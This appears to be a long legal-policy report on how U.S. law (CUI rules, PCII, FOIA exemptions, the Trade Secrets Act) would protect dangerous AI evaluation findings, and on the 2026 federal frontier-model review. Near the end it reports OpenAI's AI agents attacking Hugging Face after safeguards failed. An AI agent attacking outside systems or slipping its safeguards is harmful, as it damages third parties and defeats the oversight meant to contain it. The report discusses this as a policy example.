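If an engineer pasted CAISI's report into a chatbot, the system running the chatbot would be processing CUI and would have to meet the standard too. The developer would also need to keep the report out of the training data for new models, or the controlled information could reappear in a model's answers. In March 2026, ISOO issued a notice on the responsible use of AI with classified information and CUI.

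### Agreements with outside recipients

CAISI's agreements with outside recipients can take any form that the agency head approves. A state health department might sign a memorandum of understanding, while an individual virologist might sign a nondisclosure agreement based on ISOO's 2020 template. The Code of Federal Regulations requires every such agreement to state that:

- the recipient must handle the information according to the 2010 order, the regulation and the Registry;
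- misuse is subject to the penalties in applicable laws, regulations and government-wide policies; and
- the recipient must report any failure to follow the handling rules to the agency that shared the information.

Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) describes the purchasing rules proposed in June 2026 as giving civilian agencies' contractors duties that have traditionally applied to defence contractors. Contractors would have to report CUI incidents by a deadline, according to *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. These terms would not cover a developer that cooperated with CAISI voluntarily.

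CAISI may need to share information before anyone can sign an agreement. During an outbreak, for example, it might want to send the table to every state health laboratory in one afternoon. If CAISI cannot make an agreement but its mission requires it to share the table, it must tell each laboratory that the government "strongly encourages" it to protect the CUI, and that the same protections should accompany the information if the laboratory passes it on.

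Such encouragement has no legal force. A laboratory that had signed no agreement could publish the table without breaking the CUI rule. Another law might prohibit publication, such as an export control or a statute that directly binds people who receive a particular type of information. The Trade Secrets Act would not help much, because its criminal penalty applies mainly to federal employees.

Agreements also may not bind later recipients of the information. The regulation allows people outside government to receive CUI from each other. If a laboratory with an agreement forwarded the table to a university, the laboratory would still have to follow the rules, but the university would have no agreement with CAISI. With a DL ONLY list, forwarding the table would breach the laboratory's agreement unless CAISI had put the university on the list.

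Congress, courts and the Government Accountability Office can receive CUI without a written agreement. Under the regulation, agencies are to make agreements with foreign recipients and to encourage protection "to the extent possible". CAISI could decide what to ask of a foreign AI institute, but could not create a separate marking system for their exchanges.

In an emergency, the agency head or the senior official in charge of CUI can also waive the program's requirements, including those for sharing with outsiders, unless another law forbids it. CAISI would still have to tell recipients that the information was CUI. The senior CUI official would have to set out other ways of protecting it and restore the normal rules as soon as the emergency ended. The government could therefore quickly share a warning about an imminent biological threat, but it could not later impose handling duties on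 a recipient that had never accepted them.

### When control ends

Ending CUI protection is called "decontrolling". Under the regulation, agencies should decontrol information as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection. An agency can do this by publishing the information, and any authorised holder can ask the agency to decontrol it. Control can also end automatically on a date or event that the agency chose in advance, or when the underlying law no longer requires it.

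Under the regulation, agencies should mark CUI with a date or event for decontrol "where feasible". ISOO's September 2026 notice is stricter and instructs agencies to include one with all CUI. The event must be one that any authorised holder could foresee and verify. For a software flaw, the public release of a patch would work well. For the biology transcripts, "when the danger has passed" would fail the test because nobody could verify it. Withdrawing or fixing the model would not be a suitable event either, because its earlier answers would remain just as dangerous. CAISI might choose "when the developer publishes the transcripts", since that would end the business reason for control, or it might set a distant date and review the decision before then.

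Decontrolling the transcripts would free their holders from the CUI handling rules but would not authorise anyone to publish them. CAISI would still have to follow the law and its own policies on public release. A leak would not decontrol the transcripts, so CAISI employees would have to keep protecting their copies even if someone posted the text online. CAISI could not decontrol them to hide the leak or avoid responsibility for it.

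Old records can lose their protection through a clerical mistake. When an agency transfers records to the National Archives, it must indicate on the transfer form that any CUI still needs control. If it forgets, the Archives may assume that the agency has decontrolled the records, even if the pages are still marked. This is a weakness for the transcripts, because dangerous biological instructions could remain useful for decades.

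### Misuse and sanctions

Misuse of CUI can be accidental or deliberate. A CAISI employee would misuse CUI by leaving the transcripts on a train or by sending them to someone not on the DL ONLY list. Agencies must have procedures for reporting and investigating such incidents. ISOO reports its findings to the responsible agency but does not punish anyone.

The regulation creates no fines or prison sentences, but agency heads may discipline their staff where another law gives them that power. If the law behind a CUI category has its own sanctions, the agency must follow them. For the invented finding, a CAISI employee who unlawfully revealed the developer's secrets could face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act.

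The developer's engineer and the state scientist face much lighter penalties. They are not federal employees, so CAISI cannot suspend or dismiss them. It could stop sharing information with them or seek whatever remedies their agreements provide. Their own employers might punish them too, but a person who leaked the transcripts to cause harm would probably not care about losing a job.

CUI status also does not change legal protections for whistleblowers. Suppose CAISI had tested the same model earlier and missed its ability to help novices. The agency could not mark records of this mistake as CUI to avoid embarrassment. An employee's right to report it to Congress or an inspector general would depend on whistleblower law, not on whether the records were marked CUI.

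### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

Under section 2002.44 of the regulation, as under the 2010 order, a CUI marking does not decide a FOIA request. The section also forbids agencies from citing FOIA as the authority for controlling information, so CAISI could not mark the transcripts as CUI just because it expected to withhold them under Exemption 4.

A law that requires an agency to keep a type of information confidential may justify a CUI category and also qualify under FOIA Exemption 3. The agency still has to do the two analyses separately.

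If no exemption covered part of the transcripts, CAISI would have to release that part, and the requester could publish it. CAISI's own copy might still be CUI, because the regulation does not automatically treat a FOIA response as a public release. An agency can adopt a policy that treats every FOIA response as one. Without such a policy, CAISI employees might have to keep the pages locked up even after the requester had published them.

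### CUI compared with Secret

The table compares the two forms of CUI with information classified as Secret.

| | CUI Basic | CUI Specified | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | No clearance and no general citizenship test; access must further a lawful government purpose | Same as Basic, unless the governing law sets conditions | Background investigation, clearance, nondisclosure agreement and need to know; almost always US citizens |
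| Premises | Any controlled environment, including a cubicle; one physical barrier elsewhere | Governing law's rules, with Basic rules filling gaps | Approved premises and secure storage, such as an approved safe |
| Computers | At least moderate confidentiality on federal systems; NIST SP 800-171 on private ones | Governing law's rules, with Basic standards filling gaps | Only systems the government has authorised for Secret information |
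| Penalties | Discipline for federal staff; remedies under agreements for outsiders; any penalties in the underlying law | Any penalties in the governing law, along with discipline and remedies under agreements | Discipline, loss of clearance and possible criminal prosecution |
| Speed of sharing | Same day if the recipient is ready to protect it; agreements and computer upgrades can take longer | Similar to Basic, unless the governing law restricts recipients or methods | Same day between cleared people on approved systems; often months for someone who needs a clearance |

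## The federal review of frontier models in 2026

The federal government already holds findings much like the invented one. CAISI has testing agreements with five AI developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second review, led by security agencies, with a classified part and a part that depends on agreements with companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, never mentions CUI. Bot Mutiny's account of the review records the government has withheld doesn't describe any CUI markings either. Agencies could still be marking their own copies, since they don't have to announce it.

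### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first two developers to sign. They agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover all frontier companies.

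Under an agreement of this kind, CAISI could learn about the biological danger from the developer's transcripts or by repeating the exercise on the unreleased model. CAISI's own results would be easier to protect as proprietary business information than results from a freely available model, because the developer would have shared a confidential product. This argument would weaken once the developer released the model and anyone could run the same test. The strength of the protection also depends on the legal form of the agreement and on trade secrets law.

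CAISI has also tested models without needing their developers' help. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, reporting security weaknesses and comparing the models with American ones. DeepSeek had already released these models publicly, so CAISI had no confidential information from the developer to protect.

### The instruction to stop publishing

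In June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser. He cited a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow".

The headline describes the administration's concern only in general terms. A more specific reason may be that the executive order, signed a week before the story, called for a classified measure of cyber capability. If CAISI kept publishing detailed cyber scores for the same models, outsiders could start to infer the classified threshold. This would not explain why CAISI should stop publishing on other subjects, or on models that any foreign government could download and test.

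Budd supported a role in testing for the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. But he argued that CAISI's published work helped outside researchers and warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and publish "to the extent possible", which would allow it to withhold dangerous details.

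CAISI does not need a CUI authority to leave an evaluation unpublished, because the CUI rule restricts how agencies label and share information but does not require them to publish it. An unpublished evaluation can still be requested under FOIA.

A general halt on publication is also much less selective than CUI markings, which would let CAISI restrict the transcripts and still publish the one-page warning. Under the reported instruction, it could publish neither. Some work involving CAISI was made public later in the year, including the DualChem results in October, but Scale AI released those itself.

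### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They were to use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST consults on the design of the process, and the order does not mention CAISI by name.

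Agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate, though the order explicitly makes the director responsible only for deciding which models are covered. A developer without cleared staff might learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not which tests it had failed, which would make the problem harder to fix. The developer's own test results would stay unclassified.

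The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that gave novices dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Its developer would have to approach the government through a CAISI agreement or by contacting an agency. If the model were also good at hacking, agencies could get access to it under the order and might choose to test its biology capabilities as well.

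### What the order leaves to agreement

The same section of the order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order has no provision on classifying the framework.

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Those partners may receive the model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier plan proposed a 90-day review, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

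The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or leak material. These requirements mainly protect the developer from government carelessness or dishonesty. A developer might, for example, ask the government to screen the officials who will use its model. CUI Basic does not require such screening, so the framework could offer companies a protection that the CUI program does not.

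The order does not set matching duties for a developer that receives the government's findings, but agencies could put such duties in an agreement. If the findings were unclassified and fell within a CUI category, the agreement would also need the standard CUI terms.

A short OMB policy written for the purpose would be a much safer basis than the order for controlling unclassified findings as CUI. An agency might argue, with some force, that the order is already a government-wide policy that allows this, since the president issued it and it calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. But those requirements apply to government access to covered models. They do not describe a type of information that every agency must protect, and they would not obviously cover a biological finding.

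### How voluntary the review is

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. The Congressional Research Service warned that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or reviewers have too little time. The Mondaq analysis suggested participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

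According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The bureau relied on an export-control power that it had never before used to restrict access to an AI model. Partners designated by the government regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

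CUI rules could limit which officials saw a developer's transcripts, but they would not stop those officials from using the transcripts as a reason to restrict the model. A developer might therefore hesitate to volunteer a dangerous finding even if it trusted the agency to keep the finding confidential.

### The framework and the clearinghouse

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had completed the voluntary framework on time. The official would not describe its contents. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the White House also did not disclose who was reviewing the models. Allen described the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, it would not cover open models like DeepSeek's, which CAISI had been testing and writing about in public.

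The framework was still secret in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". The public therefore knew about the Astra review but could not compare its findings with OpenAI's claims about the model.

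The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports from several industries, decides which flaws are most urgent and coordinates the fixes. It therefore suits the thousands of flaws that Claude Mythos found better than it suits findings from a biology exercise. The government has not named the companies taking part or published the terms of their participation.

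GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy noted that these protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and would expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. A senior official conceded at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Congressional Research Service and commentators cited by Faegre Drinker also warned that attackers could target GOLD EAGLE's large collection of unpatched flaws.

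### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy filed its FOIA request on 7 August, four days after the official's statement, and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text and terms, the participants' identities, and the process for granting access to models, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its proposed court order would require the agencies to release all non-exempt records by 30 September, along with an index justifying anything they withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

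Protect Democracy agreed with the government in September to narrow its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information reported that the government still withheld everything it found. The index sent with the 30 October reply lists three groups of records, which Bot Mutiny describes as follows.

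| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. On legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which it said included discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Agencies conventionally use Exemption 5 to withhold drafts containing legal advice, but withholding this one leaves the public without any statement of the legal basis for either program.

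The claim that the framework is classified is harder to understand. Protect Democracy took the White House official's August remark about not broadcasting unclassified things as an admission that the framework was not classified. Less than three months later, the government claimed Exemption 1, which covers classified information.

The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or may have known that only parts of the framework were classified. Or the government may have classified the document after receiving the request, which Obama's classification order permits under strict conditions. According to the letter, disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase falls between the order's standards for Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"), so it does not show which level the government chose.

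Protect Democracy alleges that the government had already shared the framework with selected AI companies. Sharing a classified document would normally require cleared readers and approved systems at each company. The same applies to the 28 messages to AI labs. Some labs have cleared employees, so the claim is possible, but the government would need to explain how it sent them classified material. Had the framework stayed unclassified, agencies could have shared it with uncleared staff under nondisclosure agreements. They might also have treated it as CUI if they found an authority covering it.

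The government's other grounds for withholding the framework also have weaknesses. The Exemption 3 claim depends on the 2015 cybersecurity Act, which mainly protects threat information and defensive measures that others share with the government. Rules written by officials don't fit that description well, though passages drawn from company submissions might. Under Exemption 5, courts generally do not let agencies use the deliberative process privilege to withhold a policy they have adopted, and a document given to outside companies is hard to describe as internal. The government also relied on the presidential communications privilege, which is broader.

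The claim for the partners' names is stronger because the underlying customer lists are ordinary commercial information and would also be good candidates for the CUI category on proprietary business information. The first of the 28 messages predates the framework by five weeks, so the government was approving partners before it had finished the rules for doing so.

Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to describe how much of any withheld document they could not release. The government replied that it could not reasonably separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. If the dispute goes to court, the government will have to justify each exemption. Judges usually give weight to official predictions of national security harm, but they can read the records privately to check whether some passages are harmless.

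### British testers and requests from Congress

The administration also reportedly asked AI labs to withhold new models from British government testers until the American review was complete. The order gives the U.S. government access before "other trusted partners", so the request fits that sequence if British testers count as such partners. But the order does not mention foreign testers, and the framework is voluntary.

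CUI could not support such a request, because the program does not cover an unreleased model on a developer's own servers. CAISI could put a limited dissemination control on its own results to keep them from foreign governments, but the British could run the same tests and get the same results. They might also find a danger that the Americans had missed, and a delay would leave the developer less time to fix it before release. Altman told the news site Axios in September that working closely with safety institutes in both countries would become more important as models grew more capable.

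In November, President Trump directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress asked about their work, and to coordinate their responses with the White House. A news summary published alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* described the directive as covering pending and new requests. The directive would presumably apply to AI developers' work under federal contracts. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that a developer had voluntarily submitted to the government, because a voluntary review need not involve a contract.

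Agencies can give CUI to Congress without a written agreement, but the November directive could make it slower for a committee to get the same information from a contractor. If the developer had produced the biology transcripts without any government involvement, the CUI rule would not hinder the committee's request for them, and the directive probably would not either.

### Secrecy and publication

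The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. This argument is most convincing for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and an attacker could learn from a test that required the model to break into a realistic system. If the trusted partners were named, hackers could also learn which companies had early access to powerful hacking tools.

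These reasons apply much less to the procedure. The published order already reveals that the NSA director decides which models are covered, that the government may have access for 30 days, and that officials help select the partners. A fuller description of who reviews a model, how a company applies to be a partner, and what happens when reviewers disagree with a developer would not help anyone attack a computer. The government could remove any passages of the seven-page framework that contain sensitive security measures.

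Secrecy about procedure also harms people outside the review. Protect Democracy argued that companies excluded from early access cannot know why, and that Congress cannot oversee terms it has never seen. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also asked for the framework's release, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August lawmakers were already attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

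Protect Democracy's best example in favour of publishing findings is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had released a 37-page technical report, and the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research had published an independent analysis based on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Other developers could read how the safeguards had failed and check their own, but they could not tell whether the government's review tested for the same failure.

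The example has limits because OpenAI was explaining a past attack and could try to prevent a repeat, whereas fixing the model would not make the biology transcripts safe to publish. METR and Redwood's approach suits the one-page warning and perhaps the table of results, since other developers can learn what to look for from a careful analysis that omits the model's answers.

Publication could also discourage companies from taking part. A developer that expected CAISI to announce a damaging result just before a product launch might stop submitting models, and the order would not let the government require it to continue. CAISI could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to give the developer a fixed period to respond and then publish a short summary. The Warner bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would make NSA review mandatory and enforce it with penalties. Companies could then no longer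 withhold their models to avoid publicity, but an intelligence agency would have the leading role in deciding what the public learned.

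## How the law protects secrets that companies volunteer

A developer that volunteers a dangerous finding may worry that a journalist will obtain it through a records request, that an injured person will use it in court, or that a regulator will act on it. The CUI rule governs how agencies handle the finding but does little to prevent any of these outcomes. Congress has addressed them in several statutes, most fully in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002.

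### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

The 2002 Act is part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. The White House had proposed only a FOIA exemption for information about infrastructure weaknesses. A House committee expanded this into a wider set of protections, including some that industry wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Information that qualifies becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII).

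The detailed rules are in 6 CFR Part 29, which eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. A revision that the Federal Register (2022) published mainly updated names and definitions. A submission has five steps:

1. The company sends the information to the PCII Program Office or to a federal employee whom the program's manager has designated to receive it. The office belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
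2. The company adds an "express statement" that it is volunteering the information and expects protection under the Act.
3. Someone at the company signs a certificate that the information is not customarily in the public domain.
4. The office acknowledges the submission within 30 days and gives it a tracking number.
5. The program manager reviews the information and, if it qualifies, validates it as PCII. The office then marks it.

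Companies can submit information online, by post or by telephone, but a caller must send a written statement within 15 days, according to CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*.

A properly made submission has full protection from the day the office receives it. The regulation sets no deadline for validation, so this provisional protection could last a long time. If the manager doubts that the information qualifies, the company has 30 days to explain why it does. The company can also withdraw the submission before the final decision, or ask the office to return or destroy it if it is rejected. A developer unsure whether its finding qualifies would therefore risk little by submitting it.

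Once the manager has validated information, it stops being PCII only if the company asks in writing or the office discovers that it was already customarily public when the company submitted it, so a later leak would not end the protection.

### Records requests, lawsuits and regulators

Section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024) exempts Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) and the name of the company that submitted it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. State and local governments that receive PCII cannot release it under their own disclosure laws either.

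The exemption works through FOIA's Exemption 3. To qualify, a statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding or identify fairly specifically what the agency may withhold. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number. An agency relying on Exemption 3 does not have to show that release would cause harm.

The protection against lawsuits is more unusual. Suppose someone used the invented model to make a pathogen, and the victims sued the developer. If the transcripts were PCII and the developer had submitted them in good faith, the victims could not use them directly in a civil case without the developer's written consent. Validation conclusively establishes good faith. The regulation extends this protection to drafts and copies that the developer keeps, and to the pretrial stage when each side demands documents from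 the other. It does not prevent prosecutors from using the transcripts in criminal cases.

The victims could still get around it, because the Act bars only "direct" use and leaves everyone free to obtain the same information by other lawful means. They could hire experts to repeat the exercise on the model. They could also argue that transcripts from the developer's own servers count as independently obtained, because the government would not have supplied them. The regulation's wording is against them, but since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

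A California case suggests that courts may read the protections narrowly. Santa Clara County submitted its digital map to the PCII program, then argued that federal law barred it from releasing the map under state law. In 2009 a state appeals court disagreed, holding that the disclosure restrictions bind governments that receive PCII, not the body that submitted it. The case was about a public records request, but the victims' lawyers could use the same distinction.

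Agencies cannot use PCII for "collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the program manager and the company consent in writing. CUI has no equivalent rule. If the developer's transcripts were PCII, the Commerce Department would struggle to cite them as grounds for restricting the model. The department might argue that the restriction protected infrastructure and so was not "collateral", or it could test the model itself and rely on its own results. Volunteering information does not satisfy a separate legal duty to report it, so a company may have to send the same facts to a regulator without that protection.

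A federal employee who knowingly discloses PCII without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job. The penalty does not cover anyone outside the federal government. State agencies normally agree to handle leaks under their own criminal or employment codes, and contractors' staff sign nondisclosure agreements. The program manager can also bar anyone who misuses PCII from receiving more. The company cannot sue to enforce the Act, because Congress created no private right of action.

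PCII has stricter rules on readers than CUI Basic. CISA runs background checks on readers where practicable, which would help keep the transcripts from someone with bad intentions. But the rules mainly allow sharing with government employees and contractors. A university virologist would probably need a government contract to read the transcripts, and a rival developer normally could not read them. The government could instead publish a warning based on them, as long as it protected the developer's identity and business secrets. Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can see PCII without the company's consent.

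### Whether an AI finding would qualify

To qualify for protection, information must be "not customarily in the public domain and related to the security of critical infrastructure" or of the systems that support it. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Qualifying information can be about possible attacks on this infrastructure, how well it could resist them, or operational problems connected with them.

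A list of flaws in software that power companies or hospitals use would easily fall under the Act. The Act covers computer attacks as well as physical ones, and an unpatched flaw is evidence of how an attack might succeed. The results of a test in which a model broke into a replica of a water utility's control system would also be covered.

A general finding about hacking ability is less certain to be protected. If a developer reported only that its model could write working exploits for most of the programs it examined, CISA might ask which infrastructure the finding concerned. The developer could reply that the Act protects information about any software that even indirectly affects a critical facility, and that thousands of such facilities run the tested programs. This argument would be strong if the model had been tested on a common operating system, but weak if it had been tested only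 on artificial practice problems.

The biological finding probably doesn't meet the definition, which mentions threats to public health only to describe an attack on infrastructure, whereas a pathogen attacks people. The developer could argue that a severe epidemic would overwhelm hospitals, which are critical infrastructure, but by that reasoning almost any information about a dangerous disease would relate to infrastructure security.

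The developer would do better to write an assessment of how hospitals would cope with the kind of attack its model could assist. PCII includes material "reasonably necessary" to explain such an assessment. The table of results might qualify as supporting material, but CISA could reasonably question whether anyone needed the full transcripts to understand a report on hospitals. The warning does not need PCII protection and could not qualify for it once public.

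A finding that fits the definition still has no PCII protection if the developer sends it only to CAISI and no one there is a designated recipient. The program manager may appoint designees at other agencies and declare whole types of infrastructure information protected in advance. CISA could therefore declare AI-discovered flaws in infrastructure software a protected type and appoint a CAISI official to receive them. It could not use this power to protect biology transcripts that fall outside the Act.

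The submission must also be voluntary, which under the U.S. Code means that the receiving agency did not use its legal powers to demand it. A company that waited for an order from the Department of Homeland Security would lose the protection.

### How much companies have used PCII

Companies were slow to use the program at first. By January 2006, more than three years after Congress passed the Act, the office had received about 290 submissions and trained roughly 750 potential users, according to GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006). The office was sharing the information within the Department of Homeland Security and, to a limited extent, with other agencies.

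GAO found that infrastructure owners did not trust the government to use their information well or keep it safe. It told the department to say more precisely what information it needed, explain who would use it and how, and show owners what they would gain. These findings are twenty years old and cannot show how much companies use PCII today, but they suggest that strong legal protection was not enough to persuade companies to volunteer their secrets. An AI developer would also want to know which officials needed its transcripts and what they would do with them.

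### Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*

If the biological finding does not qualify as PCII, its main protection from a FOIA request is Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. From 1974, many courts treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

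The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received from the food stamp program. The department lost at trial and did not appeal, so a grocery trade association took over the case. The Court held, six to three, that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

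The transcripts would probably pass this test. Developers rarely publish full answers to dangerous questions, and CAISI could promise in writing to keep them private. The table is less likely to pass, because developers often publish similar scores in "system cards", the safety reports that accompany new models. If the developer had published comparable tables for its last three models, a requester could argue that the developer did not customarily keep such tables private. The warning would fail as soon as the developer gave it to anyone who asked.

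In guidance issued after the decision, the Justice Department tells agencies to consider whether the government had indicated it would publish the information. Since CAISI has published evaluations, a developer should get the promise of privacy before handing anything over.

Requesters could also dispute whether the transcripts are "commercial". In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information is not commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. The developer's best answer is that the transcripts record research on a product it intends to sell.

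Since 2016, agencies may also withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York looked for harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. CAISI would therefore have to explain how releasing the transcripts would hurt the developer's business. The risk that a reader might cause an epidemic would not be enough by itself, though the developer could say that it would lose customers if its model's instructions were used in an attack.

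Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a "person", which includes a company but not a federal agency, so it would not protect CAISI's own tests of a freely available model. It also does not limit what regulators may do with the developer's transcripts or prevent victims from demanding the originals in a lawsuit.

### The Trade Secrets Act

FOIA exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot use FOIA itself to stop an agency from releasing its information. But the Trade Secrets Act, the likely legal basis for treating the finding as CUI, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business secrets without legal authority. An employee convicted under the Act faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

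Courts have generally read the Act as covering at least as much as Exemption 4. If the transcripts fall within the exemption, CAISI normally cannot publish them unless another law or a valid regulation authorises the release, even if its director thinks publication would help researchers.

Chrysler could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act either, but the Court held that it could challenge the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agency actions. A 1987 executive order usually requires agencies to notify a company before releasing information that may be confidential and to let it object. The developer could therefore ask a court to block CAISI from releasing the transcripts. The CUI rule gives the developer no such right, and a lawsuit would be of little use after a leak.

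The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials for disclosing secrets but does not limit how they use what they read. A Commerce Department official could study the transcripts and propose a restriction on the model without committing a crime, as long as the proposal did not reveal the developer's secrets.

### Cooperative research agreements

A federal laboratory and a company can do research together under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot pay the company. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company during this work.

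The statute also covers results that the laboratory helps to produce, which Exemption 4 mostly doesn't cover. The laboratory may protect these results for up to five years, including from FOIA requests, if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. For example, CAISI biologists could repeat the novice exercise with the developer, and CAISI could withhold the joint results even though its own staff had written some of them.

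Five years of protection for joint results may be far too short for biological instructions. Information the developer contributes has no time limit, so the developer might prefer to produce the most sensitive transcripts itself. Protecting the joint results is also optional, so a developer would want the agreement to commit CAISI to doing it.

These provisions apply only to research under a qualifying agreement, so the five-year protection is unavailable if CAISI's arrangement with the developer is an ordinary memorandum of understanding. The statute also relies on the same idea of commercial confidentiality as Exemption 4, so it would not cover a hazard that CAISI found on its own in a public model.

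### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Developers can also report software flaws under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or each other. An indicator can be a security flaw or a method of exploiting one, so much of what Claude Mythos found would qualify, though the biology transcripts would not.

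The 2015 Act exempts what companies share from federal and state disclosure laws, and sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The Act also protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information with competitors, a protection PCII does not offer. For example, a developer could warn a rival about a flaw that both their models had found. The liability protection covers only the sharing, so customers could still sue over the faulty software.

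The 2015 Act also bars regulators from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. They may still use them to inform rules about information system security. The government can use the indicators to respond to specific threats of death or serious injury and to prosecute some crimes.

Congress has let the Act lapse twice and has renewed it only for short periods. After the first lapse, in autumn 2025, Congress restored it until 30 January 2026. In February a new law extended it to 30 September, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The latest extension, in a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September, runs until 11 December 2026.

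IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that on 1 December Congress still had no deal on what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap appeared inevitable. To avoid a third lapse, Congress would have to include the 2015 Act in that stopgap or renew it separately.

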